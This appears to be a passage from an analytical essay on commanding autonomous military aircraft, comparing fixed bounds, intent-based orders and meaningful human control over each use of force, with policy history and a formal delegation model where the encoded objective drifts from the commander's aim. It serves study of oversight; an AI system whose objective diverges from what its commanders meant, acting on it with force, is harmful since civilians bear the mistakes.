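For as much of a mission as they can, supporters of explicit tasks would give a machine only orders that people can state exactly, test beforehand and check afterwards, and would let it choose freely only inside measurable limits. If a commander forbids engagements within ten kilometres of a border, for example, the aircraft can follow the order without any information about why the border matters. In the radar example, the eight aircraft could choose which sector to search next, but they could not search outside the area, stay longer than 40 minutes or attack an object that does not match the target profile.

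Germany's normal-tacticians similarly wanted infantry attacks to follow a set drill. Their opponents could reply that a trained officer notices when the drill no longer fits the situation. That argument is weaker for autonomous systems, because a machine may not notice.

The best reason to rely on fixed bounds is that some of them still hold when the aircraft misidentifies an object. A time limit needs only a clock and a limit on the number of engagements needs only a counter, so both work even if the aircraft mistakes a crane lorry for a radar. An area limit needs a correct position, which an enemy can corrupt with false navigation signals. The target profile gives the least protection, because the aircraft applies it with the same sensors and software whose mistakes the commander wants to contain.

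Bounds are also easier to test. Engineers can fly an aircraft towards the edge of an area many times, in simulation and in the air, and count how often it turns back. They cannot do the same for "use good judgement about the evening crossing" until they agree on what good judgement would be in each situation. After the mission, they can check the aircraft's log to see whether it engaged a target in the 41st minute, but it can take people much longer to agree on whether it served the commander's purpose.

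### Five ways to delegate

In *Delegation Architectures*, a mid-2000s paper on uncrewed military vehicles, Christopher Miller distinguishes five things a supervisor can give a subordinate, each of which imposes a different duty. The table applies them to the unarmed radar search.

| What the commander gives | Instance from the radar search | What the machine must do |
|---|---|---|
| A goal, meaning a state of the world to bring about | By the end of the flight, the map shows every mobile radar in the area | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it cannot |
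| A full or partial plan, meaning a series of actions | Fly parallel lanes from south to north, then return to base | Follow the plan whatever the outcome, or report that it cannot |
| A prohibition | Do not leave the stated area | Avoid the forbidden action or state if possible, and report if not |
| A positive requirement | Photograph each radar from two directions | Do it if possible, and report if not |
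| Priorities | A radar within range of the crossing counts five times as much as one outside it | Choose whatever scores best |

Commanders can combine all five duties in one order, but the differences between them explain why supporters of explicit tasks tend to prefer plans, prohibitions and requirements. An aircraft following a plan flies its lanes even after finding a promising road. This wastes information but lets the commander predict where the aircraft will be. A goal allows any available means, including some the commander never considered.

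Priorities are also a weak safeguard because a machine that works from them always has a best available choice, so it never has to stop and report failure. It can also accept a harm in exchange for enough gains elsewhere. If the commander enters harm to a civilian vehicle as a large negative score, the value of enough radars will outweigh it, whereas a prohibition on that harm applies however many radars are at stake.

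Miller's duties rely heavily on reporting, which requires a working link. For aircraft that have lost contact, the commander has to replace "report" with a fallback. The words "if possible" also make Miller's prohibitions weaker than a bound, which would require an aircraft that cannot finish its search inside the area to leave the search unfinished.

Miller thinks a supervisor should be able to give loose guidance or close instructions as the situation requires, and should be more explicit when in doubt about what the subordinate can do. In his view, more specific instructions generally, but not always, bring the result closer to what the commander wants, so he would keep priorities available for unexpected situations.

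### Plays and priorities

Miller's "playbook" interface is based on team sports, where a coach calls a play by name and trained players work out the details. The operator and the software share a model of how tasks break down into smaller tasks. In the prototype for uncrewed combat aircraft, the operator first chooses one of three types of mission, such as denying the enemy the use of an airfield. The shared model specifies that this mission has an approach, an attack and a departure, and may require action against air defences.

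The operator must then supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The operator can then press "Finish Plan" to have an automated planner complete the rest, or specify more details, such as whether the aircraft should approach in formation or dispersed. In extreme cases, five selections are enough to produce a workable plan for several aircraft. The planner also reports when it cannot find a workable plan, for instance because the target is beyond the aircraft's fuel range.

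For the radar search, an operator using a play might enter the area, the time limit and the return point, and the system would then work out the lanes. The operator could inspect the completed plan before activation, which is much of the interface's appeal to people who favor explicit tasks within fixed bounds. The prototype accepted only plans and positive requirements. Miller expected that supporting prohibitions would take little more than an addition to the interface, while supporting goals would also require changes to the task model.

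Miller's team built the "policy" interface to set priorities for sharing scarce communications capacity on a battlefield. A commander writes general statements in advance. Each gives a value to a type of request, according to who is asking, where the information comes from, where it is going and what it contains. Any request for weather information might get 0.2, while a request for weather data from a particular satellite for a reconnaissance task gets 0.8. The software checks the statements in order, usually from the most specific to the most general, and the first match sets the value. A second program then uses these values to allocate capacity.

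Higher commanders can adjust the result, and everyone can trace how the final value was reached. In Miller's illustration, a commander values a request at 0.9. The commander's superior values it at 0.5 and has chosen to override the commander's figure, so the value drops to 0.5. The next superior values it at 0.7 and has chosen to average the two figures, which makes the final value 0.6.

Priorities of this kind suit the messages the eight aircraft send each other. A new radar position should go ahead of a routine fuel report, and a badly chosen priority would only delay a message. A bad priority in choosing targets could kill someone, so supporters of explicit tasks would let priorities decide only among actions that the bounds already permit.

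Miller's team had built only parts of this scheme, in separate systems, and had not yet tested it rigorously with users. Experiments with similar playbooks were under way. Miller warns that a poorly trained or badly matched subordinate can create more work than delegation saves.

### Writing orders for future circumstances

A play covers a familiar kind of mission. For less familiar events, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Devitt proposes an advance control directive. Before the system goes where nobody can intervene, a commander authorises defined actions for defined future circumstances and accepts responsibility for them.

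Devitt bases the proposal on the advance care directive in medicine. Since the 1970s, patients have used these documents to state which treatments they refuse if they later become unable to decide for themselves. Devitt wants to give commanders the same chance to think slowly, ahead of time, about decisions that a machine will carry out when they cannot take part.

The commander does most of the work in simulation, going through scenarios with legal advisers, engineers, simulation specialists and people with operational experience. They slow down events that happen too fast for people to follow, such as an automated response to a cyberattack, and speed up long undersea surveillance so that nobody's attention drifts. The commander then decides what the system may do and what should trigger each action. Once deployed, the system compares its sensor data with the scenarios, carries out the matching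 instructions and keeps a record to send when contact resumes.

Devitt suggests nine kinds of content for a directive and leaves each country to settle the details. The directive would describe the system and the conditions it can work in, and list the authorised missions and their parameters. It would set out the legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and the division of responsibility between the manufacturer, who designed some of the functions, and the commander, who authorised the behaviour. It would also cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines and the records the system must keep.

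For the radar search, part of a directive might look like this:

- If an aircraft detects a radar inside the area, it may circle once to fix the position.
- If it detects a radar outside the area, it records the direction and does not follow.
- If it can no longer fix its own position to within 200 metres, it returns to base.

These instructions use local information without requiring the aircraft to infer what the commander would have wanted. But ten yes-or-no conditions can combine in 1,024 ways, too many for a commander to think carefully about each one. Simulation can find some of the combinations that produce bad results, but the commander still needs a default for everything else, which under this view is the fallback.

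Devitt acknowledges that advance care directives have a poor record in medicine. Many studies have failed to link them to the outcomes that matter, because decisions near the end of life are complicated and change quickly with the patient's condition. War is no easier to foresee, but Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a person, can be limited to a few functions that people can plan for, and that it will not depart from what was agreed. The limits help a good deal, but the machine's consistency is less reassuring, since a directive can also fail because its instructions no longer fit the circumstances.

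Devitt also makes responsibility depend on how well the commander prepared. A commander who signs a directive based on partial or misleading information has not made a free decision, and so cannot bear moral responsibility for it. This sets a high standard for a document that staff may have to produce quickly before every mission. A directive does not make a use of force right, but Devitt argues that if a particular use of an autonomous weapon is justified, a directive should explain why and let others scrutinise it.

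### The American rule on time and area

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) contains a design rule close to this view. Testing and training must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with what the commander and operator intended, and within other relevant constraints. A weapon that cannot do so must terminate the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing, which means it must terminate if the communications link is down.

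The department sets no maximum area or duration and requires no cap on the number of engagements. It ties the limits to the intentions of the people in charge, so someone still has to turn those intentions into numbers. A commander who intended a weapon to roam a whole province until its fuel ran out would seem to satisfy this part of the directive, but perhaps not the rest, which also requires commanders to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, and designers to allow them "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

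The directive also limits what an approval covers. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before the armed forces field them. If the software, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures later change substantially, the weapon needs a new review. Tests must be realistic, include an adaptive enemy, and check for unanticipated behaviour. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

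This text may soon change. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. U.S. Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether such a short deadline left time to analyse the risks to American troops, and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire.

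The update was still pending in July, when the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* dated the last revision to January 2023. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new text appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the 2023 wording is still the latest available.

### Current practice

Air defence is the clearest case of autonomy inside tight bounds. When many missiles or drones arrive at once, operators may not have time to approve each shot, so they let the weapon select and engage targets while they watch. The Department of Defense exempts such weapons from senior review if they defend a base or a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle, engage only objects, not people, and leave an operator able to stop them before they do unacceptable damage. The location of what is being defended and the length of the attack largely determine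 where and for how long the weapon fires.

Drones that attack at a distance have less natural bounds, and operators often set bounds by choosing the target first. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine used small drones against airfields deep inside Russia. According to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 commentary in Just Security, operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens. The drones could then adjust their flight after losing the radio signal and use computer vision to identify and prioritise targets. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could likewise keep pursuing a selected target after the link failed.

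Armed forces sometimes allow a drone less autonomy than it is capable of. Anduril, an American manufacturer, says its Altius drone can run a whole mission under supervision, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each engagement. Other forces may allow their weapons more autonomy. Ukrainian intelligence describes the V2U, a Russian munition in use since February 2025, as autonomous, and it can reportedly select and engage targets without an operator.

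American plans also point towards more autonomy. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a revision of U.S. targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April, envisages systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not currently select or strike targets autonomously. The AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of U.S. Special Operations Command, can imagine AI determining what to hit. He adds that people must be confident it will use violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", which is roughly what bounds are meant to ensure.

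### What a smaller area and a shorter flight buy

Suppose that 200 civilian vehicles pass through the area while the armed aircraft are over it, and that the software has a 0.5 per cent chance of mistaking any one of them for a radar. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^200 ≈ 63 per cent.

If the software handles each vehicle correctly 99.5 per cent of the time, it is still more likely than not to make at least one mistake across 200 vehicles. If the commander halves both the area and the duration, and traffic is spread evenly, only 50 vehicles pass and the chance of at least one mistake falls to about 22 per cent. The commander can do this by changing two numbers, while engineers would have to cut the software's error rate to about a quarter of its current level to achieve the same result.

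The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but in practice one cause can produce many. The Department of Defense lists coding errors, false signals and decoys among the causes of weapon failure, and each could affect all eight aircraft at once if they run the same software. A second aircraft that looks at the same lorry may then repeat the first one's mistake, so its agreement is only weak evidence that the first was right.

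Suppose the software makes no mistakes on 19 missions out of 20. On the twentieth, unusual dust or a flaw in an update raises the chance of a mistake to 10 per cent for every vehicle. The average over all missions is still 0.5 per cent per vehicle, but all the mistakes happen on that one mission.

| Bounds | Vehicles | Chance of at least one mistake, if independent | Chance of at least one mistake, if concentrated in one mission in 20 | Average mistakes on the bad mission |
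|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full area, full time | 200 | 63% | 5% | 20 |
| Half the area or half the time | 100 | 39% | 5% | 10 |
| Half the area and half the time | 50 | 22% | 5% | 5 |

When mistakes are concentrated, tighter bounds reduce how much goes wrong but hardly change the chance that something does. A commander who trusted figures that assume independent mistakes would prepare for frequent small accidents rather than the rare disasters that concentrated mistakes cause.

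The 0.5 per cent error rate presumably comes from tests. If the vehicles in this area look different from those in the tests and the true rate is 5 per cent, even the tightest bounds in the table leave a 92 per cent chance of at least one mistake, assuming errors are independent. Area limits can also help by keeping the aircraft in places that resemble the test conditions.

### Sharing a cap across a group

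On the bad mission, a cap of four engagements would prevent more attacks than anything in the table. With 200 vehicles, it would stop the group after four attacks instead of 20. But the cap works only if the group can keep count of its attacks.

While the eight aircraft can exchange data, they can count their engagements together. If they lose contact with each other and each one simply obeys "no more than four", the group could make 32. The cap is certain to hold only if somebody has divided it among the aircraft beforehand, because an aircraft without contact can act only on what it has seen and done itself. Under any rule, each aircraft has a maximum number of engagements that it could make across all the situations it might meet. All eight could reach their maximums during the same 40 minutes, so the maximums must add up to four or less.

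Devitt recommends breaking down a swarm's decisions and limits before an operation so that people can understand and oversee them. Here, the breakdown is necessary because of the arithmetic.

This division reduces the number of targets the group is likely to engage. Suppose the operator allows four of eight aircraft one engagement each and the other four none. The area contains four radars, and any aircraft is equally likely to find each one. On average the group will engage fewer than two radars, because some will be found by aircraft that have no allowance or have already used it. With full contact, the group could have engaged all four.

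Aircraft can recover part of the loss through brief contact. One with an unused allowance could pass it to a neighbour while they are in range, provided it gives up the allowance before the neighbour can use it. If the message is lost, the allowance is lost too, and the group makes fewer engagements than the commander permitted rather than more.

### The cost of tight bounds

The reason to use an autonomous system is that it can act on local information, but fixed bounds prevent it from acting on some of that information. If an aircraft finds a radar the commander wanted to locate, but the radar is just outside the assigned area, the aircraft's orders forbid it to follow up.

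The exposure calculation leaves out the radars that the aircraft miss when the bounds are tightened. If the radars are spread as evenly as the traffic, halving both the area and the duration cuts the radars found and the expected number of mistakes by roughly three quarters, so the aircraft make as many mistakes per radar found as before. By the same logic, the commander could remove the risk by cancelling the mission. The Department of Defense says that reducing failures, as its directive requires, does not mean never engaging targets.

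Bounds improve the ratio when the commander knows something useful in advance. Suppose one main road carries 150 of the 200 vehicles but takes up only a tenth of the area. Excluding the road reduces the chance of a mistake to the same 22 per cent, if mistakes are independent, and gives up only a tenth of the search. The better the commander's knowledge before activation, the less of the search a bound has to give up for the same reduction in risk. But commanders most want autonomy where that knowledge is poor or quickly goes out of date. An enemy who discovers that the aircraft avoid the road may also park radars on it.

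Just Security describes a case where targeting information goes out of date during the flight. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The drones might be able to find them one by one inside the original area, but it is unclear whether the commander's approval to attack the formation still covers a single tank that may not have belonged to it. Under a strict reading of the approval, the drones would turn back even though the enemy is probably within reach, while under a looser one they would decide for themselves which tanks the commander meant.

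Rigid plans have also caused harm. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British.

Setting different bounds for different actions can reduce this drawback of explicit tasks. The aircraft could search a wide area, where a mistake only puts a false mark on a map, and use force only in a small part of it that the commander knows well. An advance control directive could also widen the search area under stated conditions, such as when two aircraft detect the same radar moving towards the edge of the search area. Both methods use local information, but only in ways that someone anticipated before activation.

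In any other situation the machine falls back. This does little harm if the commander can postpone the evening crossing, but far more if a wounded soldier is waiting.

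## The case for human control over each use of force

Suppose the armed aircraft have lost their link and one of them, 25 minutes into the flight, detects a vehicle that matches the target profile. The vehicle is inside the area, the group has engagements left, and destroying the vehicle would make the evening crossing safer. The aircraft could attack whether it was commanded by intent or confined to explicit tasks within fixed bounds. Supporters of human control object that nobody has decided to attack this vehicle. The commander only gave permission to attack vehicles of a certain kind, without knowing how many would turn up, where they would be or who would be near them.

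On the strictest version of their view, a person must make each decision to kill or destroy by judging the case at hand. Neither a statement of intent nor a set of bounds is then enough when an attack may harm people, including the enemy soldiers who operate the radar.

### Why a person should make the decision

Many critics of autonomous weapons argue that machines cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians. This argument weakens as the technology improves, but the moral argument against delegating killing to machines would apply even to aircraft that never misidentified a vehicle.

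*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains the argument in terms of agency, responsibility and dignity. Whoever uses force should intend its consequences in the specific case, be able to give reasons for using it, and answer to people who dispute those reasons. A commander who uses an autonomous weapon intends only that something of a certain kind be hit.

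A person who may lawfully fire can also choose not to, out of mercy or because something about the scene seems wrong. An autonomous weapon fires when its sensor data match a target profile. Designers could program it to hold fire when it detects a white flag, but such rules would cover only the reasons for restraint that the designers had thought of.

In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued on grounds of dignity that the taking of any human life "deserves as a minimum some deliberation" (UN News, *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*). *Crimes of Dispassion* adds that delegating killing makes it routine and erodes the moral restraint of those who do it.

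Some supporters argue that the law requires human control over each use of force. In *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems*, Asaro argues that the rules on distinguishing civilians from combatants and on proportionate force implicitly require human judgement.

People who judge weapons by their results can reply that if machines killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, requiring a human decision would lead to more civilian deaths. *Crimes of Dispassion* answers that the case for more humane machines is often abstract and idealised. That is a fair criticism of the evidence, but it does not settle the question of principle. If the machines did perform better, supporters of human control over each use of force would have to accept some additional deaths for the sake of human judgement.

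Sharkey (2018) notes in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* that the appeal to dignity is also contested. An artillery crew shelling an enemy position doesn't deliberate about each soldier there either. The best answer is that the crew's commander has at least chosen that position at that time. But Boulanin and colleagues add that a person who orders a strike based on a mobile phone signal may also be treating someone as a data point. The argument therefore supports careful human judgement, which having a person somewhere in the process does not guarantee.

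### From a British policy paper to a treaty proposal

The term *meaningful human control* entered the debate with *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by the British campaign group Article 36. Ministers had promised that weapons would always be under human control. But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had described an uncrewed aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry thought it would be "only a small technical step" to let such an aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors, as the armed version of the radar search does, and considered this lawful if the system assessed the legal principles properly.

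Article 36 replied that someone will always set the parameters of a mission, and that this alone is not sufficient control. It called for meaningful human control over *individual attacks*, with at least three elements:

- **Information.** The operator and the planners know the context of the target area, why the system has suggested a specific object, what the mission is for, and what the weapon will do there.
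- **Action.** A person takes a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** Those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

An individual attack may include several target objects, but Article 36 holds that control stops being meaningful when a system makes multiple attacks that each need timely consideration. Striking four radars parked together in a known position might therefore count as one attack, while striking four that the aircraft find in different places over 40 minutes would not. The armed version therefore fails the test even if the operator releases the aircraft with great care.

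States first discussed lethal autonomous robotics in an international forum on 30 May 2013, at the UN Human Rights Council, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013). The term "meaningful human control" then spread quickly, often without the words "over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned that the term could now mean control over a weapon system, over its selection and engagement of targets, or over each attack. Meanwhile, *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* recounts, the international campaign against "killer robots" shifted its emphasis from a ban towards a requirement of human control.

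Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) explains the campaign's treaty outline. States would accept a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. They would ban weapons that by their nature operate without it, and weapons that select people as targets from data such as weight, heat or sound. For other systems that select and engage targets, states would have to ensure control through a combination of measures, such as time for the operator to deliberate, a means of intervening, and limits on area and duration. The outline could allow some attacks that nobody approves individually, so it is looser than Article 36's original demand.

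### Approval, veto and conditions set beforehand

These differences are easier to see in what the operator does. Boulanin and colleagues, building on a classification by Daniele Amoroso and others, distinguish four ways a person can deliberate about a target during a mission. The table also includes the case where people decide only before activation.

| Arrangement | When an aircraft finds a radar | If the operator does nothing | If the link is down |
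|---|---|---|---|
| Own choice | The operator examines the scene and decides whether to attack | No attack | No attack |
| Choice from a list | The system lists possible targets and the operator picks | No attack | No attack |
| Approval | The system selects a target and the operator must agree | No attack | No attack |
| Veto | The system attacks unless the operator cancels in time | Attack | Attack, unless the orders require a fallback |
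| Prior conditions | The system attacks if the conditions are met | Attack | Attack |

The most important difference between requiring an operator's approval and giving the operator a veto is what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator is distracted or the link is jammed, a system that needs approval does not attack, but one subject only to a veto goes ahead. Once the link fails, the only human control left under a veto is the conditions set beforehand, so a commander who expects jamming should not count the veto as a safeguard.

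Asaro requires a person to decide on each attack close to the time it happens, and Article 36's requirement of "positive action" also rules out relying on a veto. By contrast, the legal scholar Mark Roorda holds that commanders keep enough control if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they deploy the weapon. A weapon that waits for a person's approval is arguably not autonomous. Boulanin and colleagues count it as remotely controlled, but only if the person really deliberates about the target.

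### Tracking and tracing

Asaro and Roorda disagree about when a person must decide. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask what makes a person responsible for an outcome. They adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, in which people are responsible for an action if it results from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. They apply this theory to people and machines acting together and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

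*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Its behaviour must change if those reasons or facts change, so getting the right result once is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe image software that correctly separated wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

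In the armed search, the commander has reason to destroy a radar because it threatens the evening crossing, and only if the attack will not cause excessive harm to civilians. Suppose an aircraft correctly identifies a radar and destroys it on an empty road. Whether it tracked the commander's reasons depends partly on what it would have done if a school bus had stopped alongside. If its target profile contains only a radar signature and a vehicle shape, it would have attacked anyway, so it did not track those reasons even on the empty road. It would also fail to track them if headquarters cancelled the crossing after the link went down, because it would go on destroying radars that no longer mattered.

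*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may hold them responsible. They need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but is responsible because they decided earlier to drink and drive.

Responsibility can disappear when two people each meet half of this condition. The engineers may know that dust makes the software mistake crane lorries for radars, but assume that the commander will allow for it. The commander accepts responsibility for the mission but overestimates the software. If an aircraft then destroys a lorry, nobody both understood the danger and saw it as theirs to prevent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recommend training for commanders as well as better design. They also doubt that an official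 procedure is enough by itself, because a commander would have to judge the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that place, the risk of tampering, and whether staff could switch it off in time.

They think present-day weapons cannot track the relevant reasons in unstructured environments, so their theory supports the critics of those weapons. It does not support the strictest view in principle, because it allows control at a distance in time and space. An attack under human control can also still be wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack can satisfy both of the theory's conditions for control, and is plainly to blame.

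### Three kinds of control, and what survives a lost link

Boulanin and colleagues turn the general idea of human control into practical measures. The user should be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in its surroundings, and should exercise judgement and intent in each specific attack. They group the measures into controls on the weapon's parameters, controls on its environment, and controls through interaction between people and the machine. They expect most missions to need all three, in a mix that depends on the weapon, the place and the user.

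One kind of control can partly substitute for another. For example, if an enemy may jam the link, Boulanin and colleagues want tighter limits on targets and a reliable fail-safe. The table applies the scheme to the armed aircraft.

| Control | In the armed search | When the link is lost | What it can replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Target profile, area, 40 minutes, four engagements, return if position is lost | Still works, apart from sensor and navigation errors | Some of the need to intervene, since less can go wrong or change |
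| Environment | Choosing an empty area, or keeping civilians out with warnings and barriers | Works only as long as civilians stay away | The judgement about civilians near a target, which the commander can make beforehand |
| Human supervision | An operator watches, and can approve or cancel attacks | Gone | Before the link is lost, it can make up for looser limits |

Neither of the remaining controls lets anyone notice that a radar crew is surrendering. Boulanin and colleagues therefore expect human interaction to be necessary in all circumstances for weapons that target people. They say weapons that target objects might not need it in narrow circumstances, where the other controls make the user certain enough that nobody protected by law is at risk.

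The armed search probably falls outside that exception. Civilian vehicles use the roads, and the commander cannot put up barriers in territory the enemy holds. Exclusion zones are more practical at sea and in the air. The commander could confine attacks to a part of the area that has no roads or houses, but would still need reason to think that it will stay free of civilians for 40 minutes. Otherwise, once the link is lost, the aircraft should search but not attack. On the strictest view, they should not attack even there, because attacking a radar could kill its crew.

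### Leaving moral decisions to people

Engineers can build this division into a team of people and machines. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO, 2023) proposes that people make every moral decision, meaning any decision that affects human values such as safety or privacy. Machines may carry out moral decisions that people have already made, but may not make their own.

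One design pattern has a person watch a machine do routine work and take over when a moral question arises. For example, if civilians unexpectedly appear while a surveillance drone is inspecting an area from low altitude, the operator decides whether to keep it low for a thorough inspection or send it higher to protect the civilians' privacy. In another pattern, the operator decides before the flight that the drone may not fly low over civilians, and the drone applies that rule. A variant lets the machine recognise that a situation is morally sensitive but leaves the decision to a person.

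Only the pattern based on prior rules works unchanged without a communications link. The variant could still be useful if an aircraft's orders are to hold fire when it detects people near a radar. The aircraft would use its limited moral recognition only to refrain from force, though it could still fail to detect the people.

The line between carrying out a decision and making one is hard to draw. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare a guided torpedo launched at a chosen ship, a naval mine that explodes when it recognises a type of ship by its sound, and an uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. The torpedo carries out a human decision, and each of the others leaves more of the decision to the machine. An aircraft resembles the torpedo if it is sent against one radar that the commander has identified, the mine if it is given a target profile, and the vessel if it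 is ordered to destroy whatever threatens the crossing.

The team also tested the idea with eight soldiers in a virtual-reality search for victims after an explosion in a block of flats, using unarmed, dog-shaped robots. Several soldiers thought human control was important but did not want to approve many of the robots' actions. They also felt less in control when they did not know what a robot was doing out of sight. The researchers concluded that more decisions should be made before the mission. A test with eight people and unarmed robots cannot show how soldiers would handle decisions to kill, but the complaint about workload would apply to any scheme that requires frequent approval.

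### Objections and replies

People use "meaningful human control" to mean that a human approves an attack, can veto it, or sets conditions for it in advance. Critics are therefore right that the phrase has no agreed content, and states can endorse it while disagreeing about which weapons it permits. Human Rights Watch defends "meaningful" as a general principle that does not vary with context, but a general principle still leaves a commander unsure what to do. The critics' objection is much weaker against the strict version, under which an informed person must act to start each attack.

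A more practical complaint, which supporters of meaningful human command also make, is that constant control defeats the purpose of autonomy. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to run robots safely: one for each vehicle, one for each payload, and a safety officer. With one payload per aircraft, the radar search would need

8 + 8 + 1 = 17 people.

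Supporters of human control can reply that they want a person to decide only on the use of force. The aircraft could still fly, search, share detections and follow a radar on their own. The commander would lose the ability to strike while the link is down, and because the radars move, a strike after the aircraft land may come too late. Under the strict view, commanders must accept this military disadvantage.

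The case for human control is weaker in defence against incoming missiles, because a missile has no crew. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that even a strict requirement of human reasoning could exempt uninhabited military targets such as missiles, rockets and drones. The exemption depends on the weapon not mistaking a crewed aircraft for a missile.

A deeper problem is that operators may approve a use of force too quickly to exercise judgement. Article 36 (2015) insisted that control must be more than pressing a button in response to a computer prompt. If four radars appear at once, an operator with ten seconds for each may accept whatever the software proposes, especially since people tend to over-trust automation. Boulanin and colleagues describe a system with such rubber-stamped approvals as an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remotely controlled one. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn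 that the operator may also take the blame for a design that gave them no real choice.

Supporters can answer that there should be no attack without enough time and information. This is consistent, but it makes the standard harder to meet than a rule that only requires a person's approval. A commander who spends an afternoon deciding which radars the aircraft may attack has more time to think than an operator with ten seconds, but knows less about the scene. Van Diggelen and colleagues would combine the two, making as many decisions as possible beforehand and letting a person make late changes. On the strict view, the commander's decisions can improve the operator's later judgement but cannot replace it.

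Finally, existing weapons already act after the last human decision. Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013) records a British minister telling the House of Commons in June 2013 that some defensive systems could run in automatic mode, with a person always setting the parameters. The torpedo is easy to reconcile with the strict view because a person chose the ship. Supporters can also cite the treaty banning anti-personnel mines as a precedent. Human Rights Watch points out that it covers mines that a victim sets off, but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control after assessing the situation.

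Anti-vehicle mines and sea mines are harder to reconcile with the strict view. They can kill a crew long after anyone made a decision, yet armed forces still use them, subject to measures such as warnings and exclusion zones. Supporters of the strict view must either condemn these weapons too or admit that conditions set in advance are sometimes enough against crewed targets. They also can no longer rely much on current practice. Boulanin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that people directly supervised all existing autonomous weapons except landmines, which cannot be supervised. If the reports about Russia's V2U are accurate, this is no longer true.

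## Whether an encoded objective can carry what the commander meant

Commanding a machine by intent works only if its encoded objective stays close to what the commander meant. Supporters of explicit tasks expect the two to differ and rely on bounds to limit the damage, while supporters of human control want a person to notice the difference before the machine uses force. They disagree largely about how big the error is and whether limits set in advance can contain it. Researchers can partly answer these questions with formal models of delegation.

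### A fixed order, a free hand or a cap

The oldest of these models comes from economics. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) traces it to Bengt Holmström's 1977 doctoral thesis, which described the tension between letting a better-informed subordinate choose freely and stopping the subordinate from pursuing other aims. In Alonso and Matouschek's *Optimal delegation* (2008), the superior chooses a set of permitted decisions, and the subordinate picks the one they prefer. Alonso and Matouschek show that the best set is a single unbroken range when the two sides' preferences are close enough.

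Suppose the unarmed aircraft must divide their 40 minutes between the eastern and western halves of the area. The right share of time for the east, s, depends on where the radars have moved, so only the aircraft can discover it. Every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The commander wants the aircraft to spend s in the east, but the encoded objective gives too much weight to eastern radars, so they aim for s + b. The loss is the square of the difference between the share they spend in the east and s, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

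If the commander fixes the share at c before the flight, the average loss is

∫₀¹ (c − s)² ds = 1/12 + (c − 1/2)².

The best fixed order is therefore c = 1/2, which gives a loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. If the commander lets the aircraft choose freely, their choice is always off by b, and the loss is b².

The commander can also allow any share up to a cap, k. When s is below k − b, the aircraft do what they like and lose b². When s is higher, they stop at the cap and lose (k − s)². The average loss is

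b²(k − b) + [b³ + (1 − k)³]/3.

A slight increase in the cap changes this at the rate b² − (1 − k)², which is zero when k = 1 − b. At that cap the loss is

b²(1 − 2b) + (2/3)b³ = b² − (4/3)b³.

The cap then binds whenever s lies between 1 − 2b and 1. It is the midpoint of that range, so it is the best fixed order for those situations. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) prove in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that no other rule, even one that involves chance, does better in this model when b is below 1/2.

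| Error b | Loss from the best fixed order | Loss from a free hand | Best cap | Loss under the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
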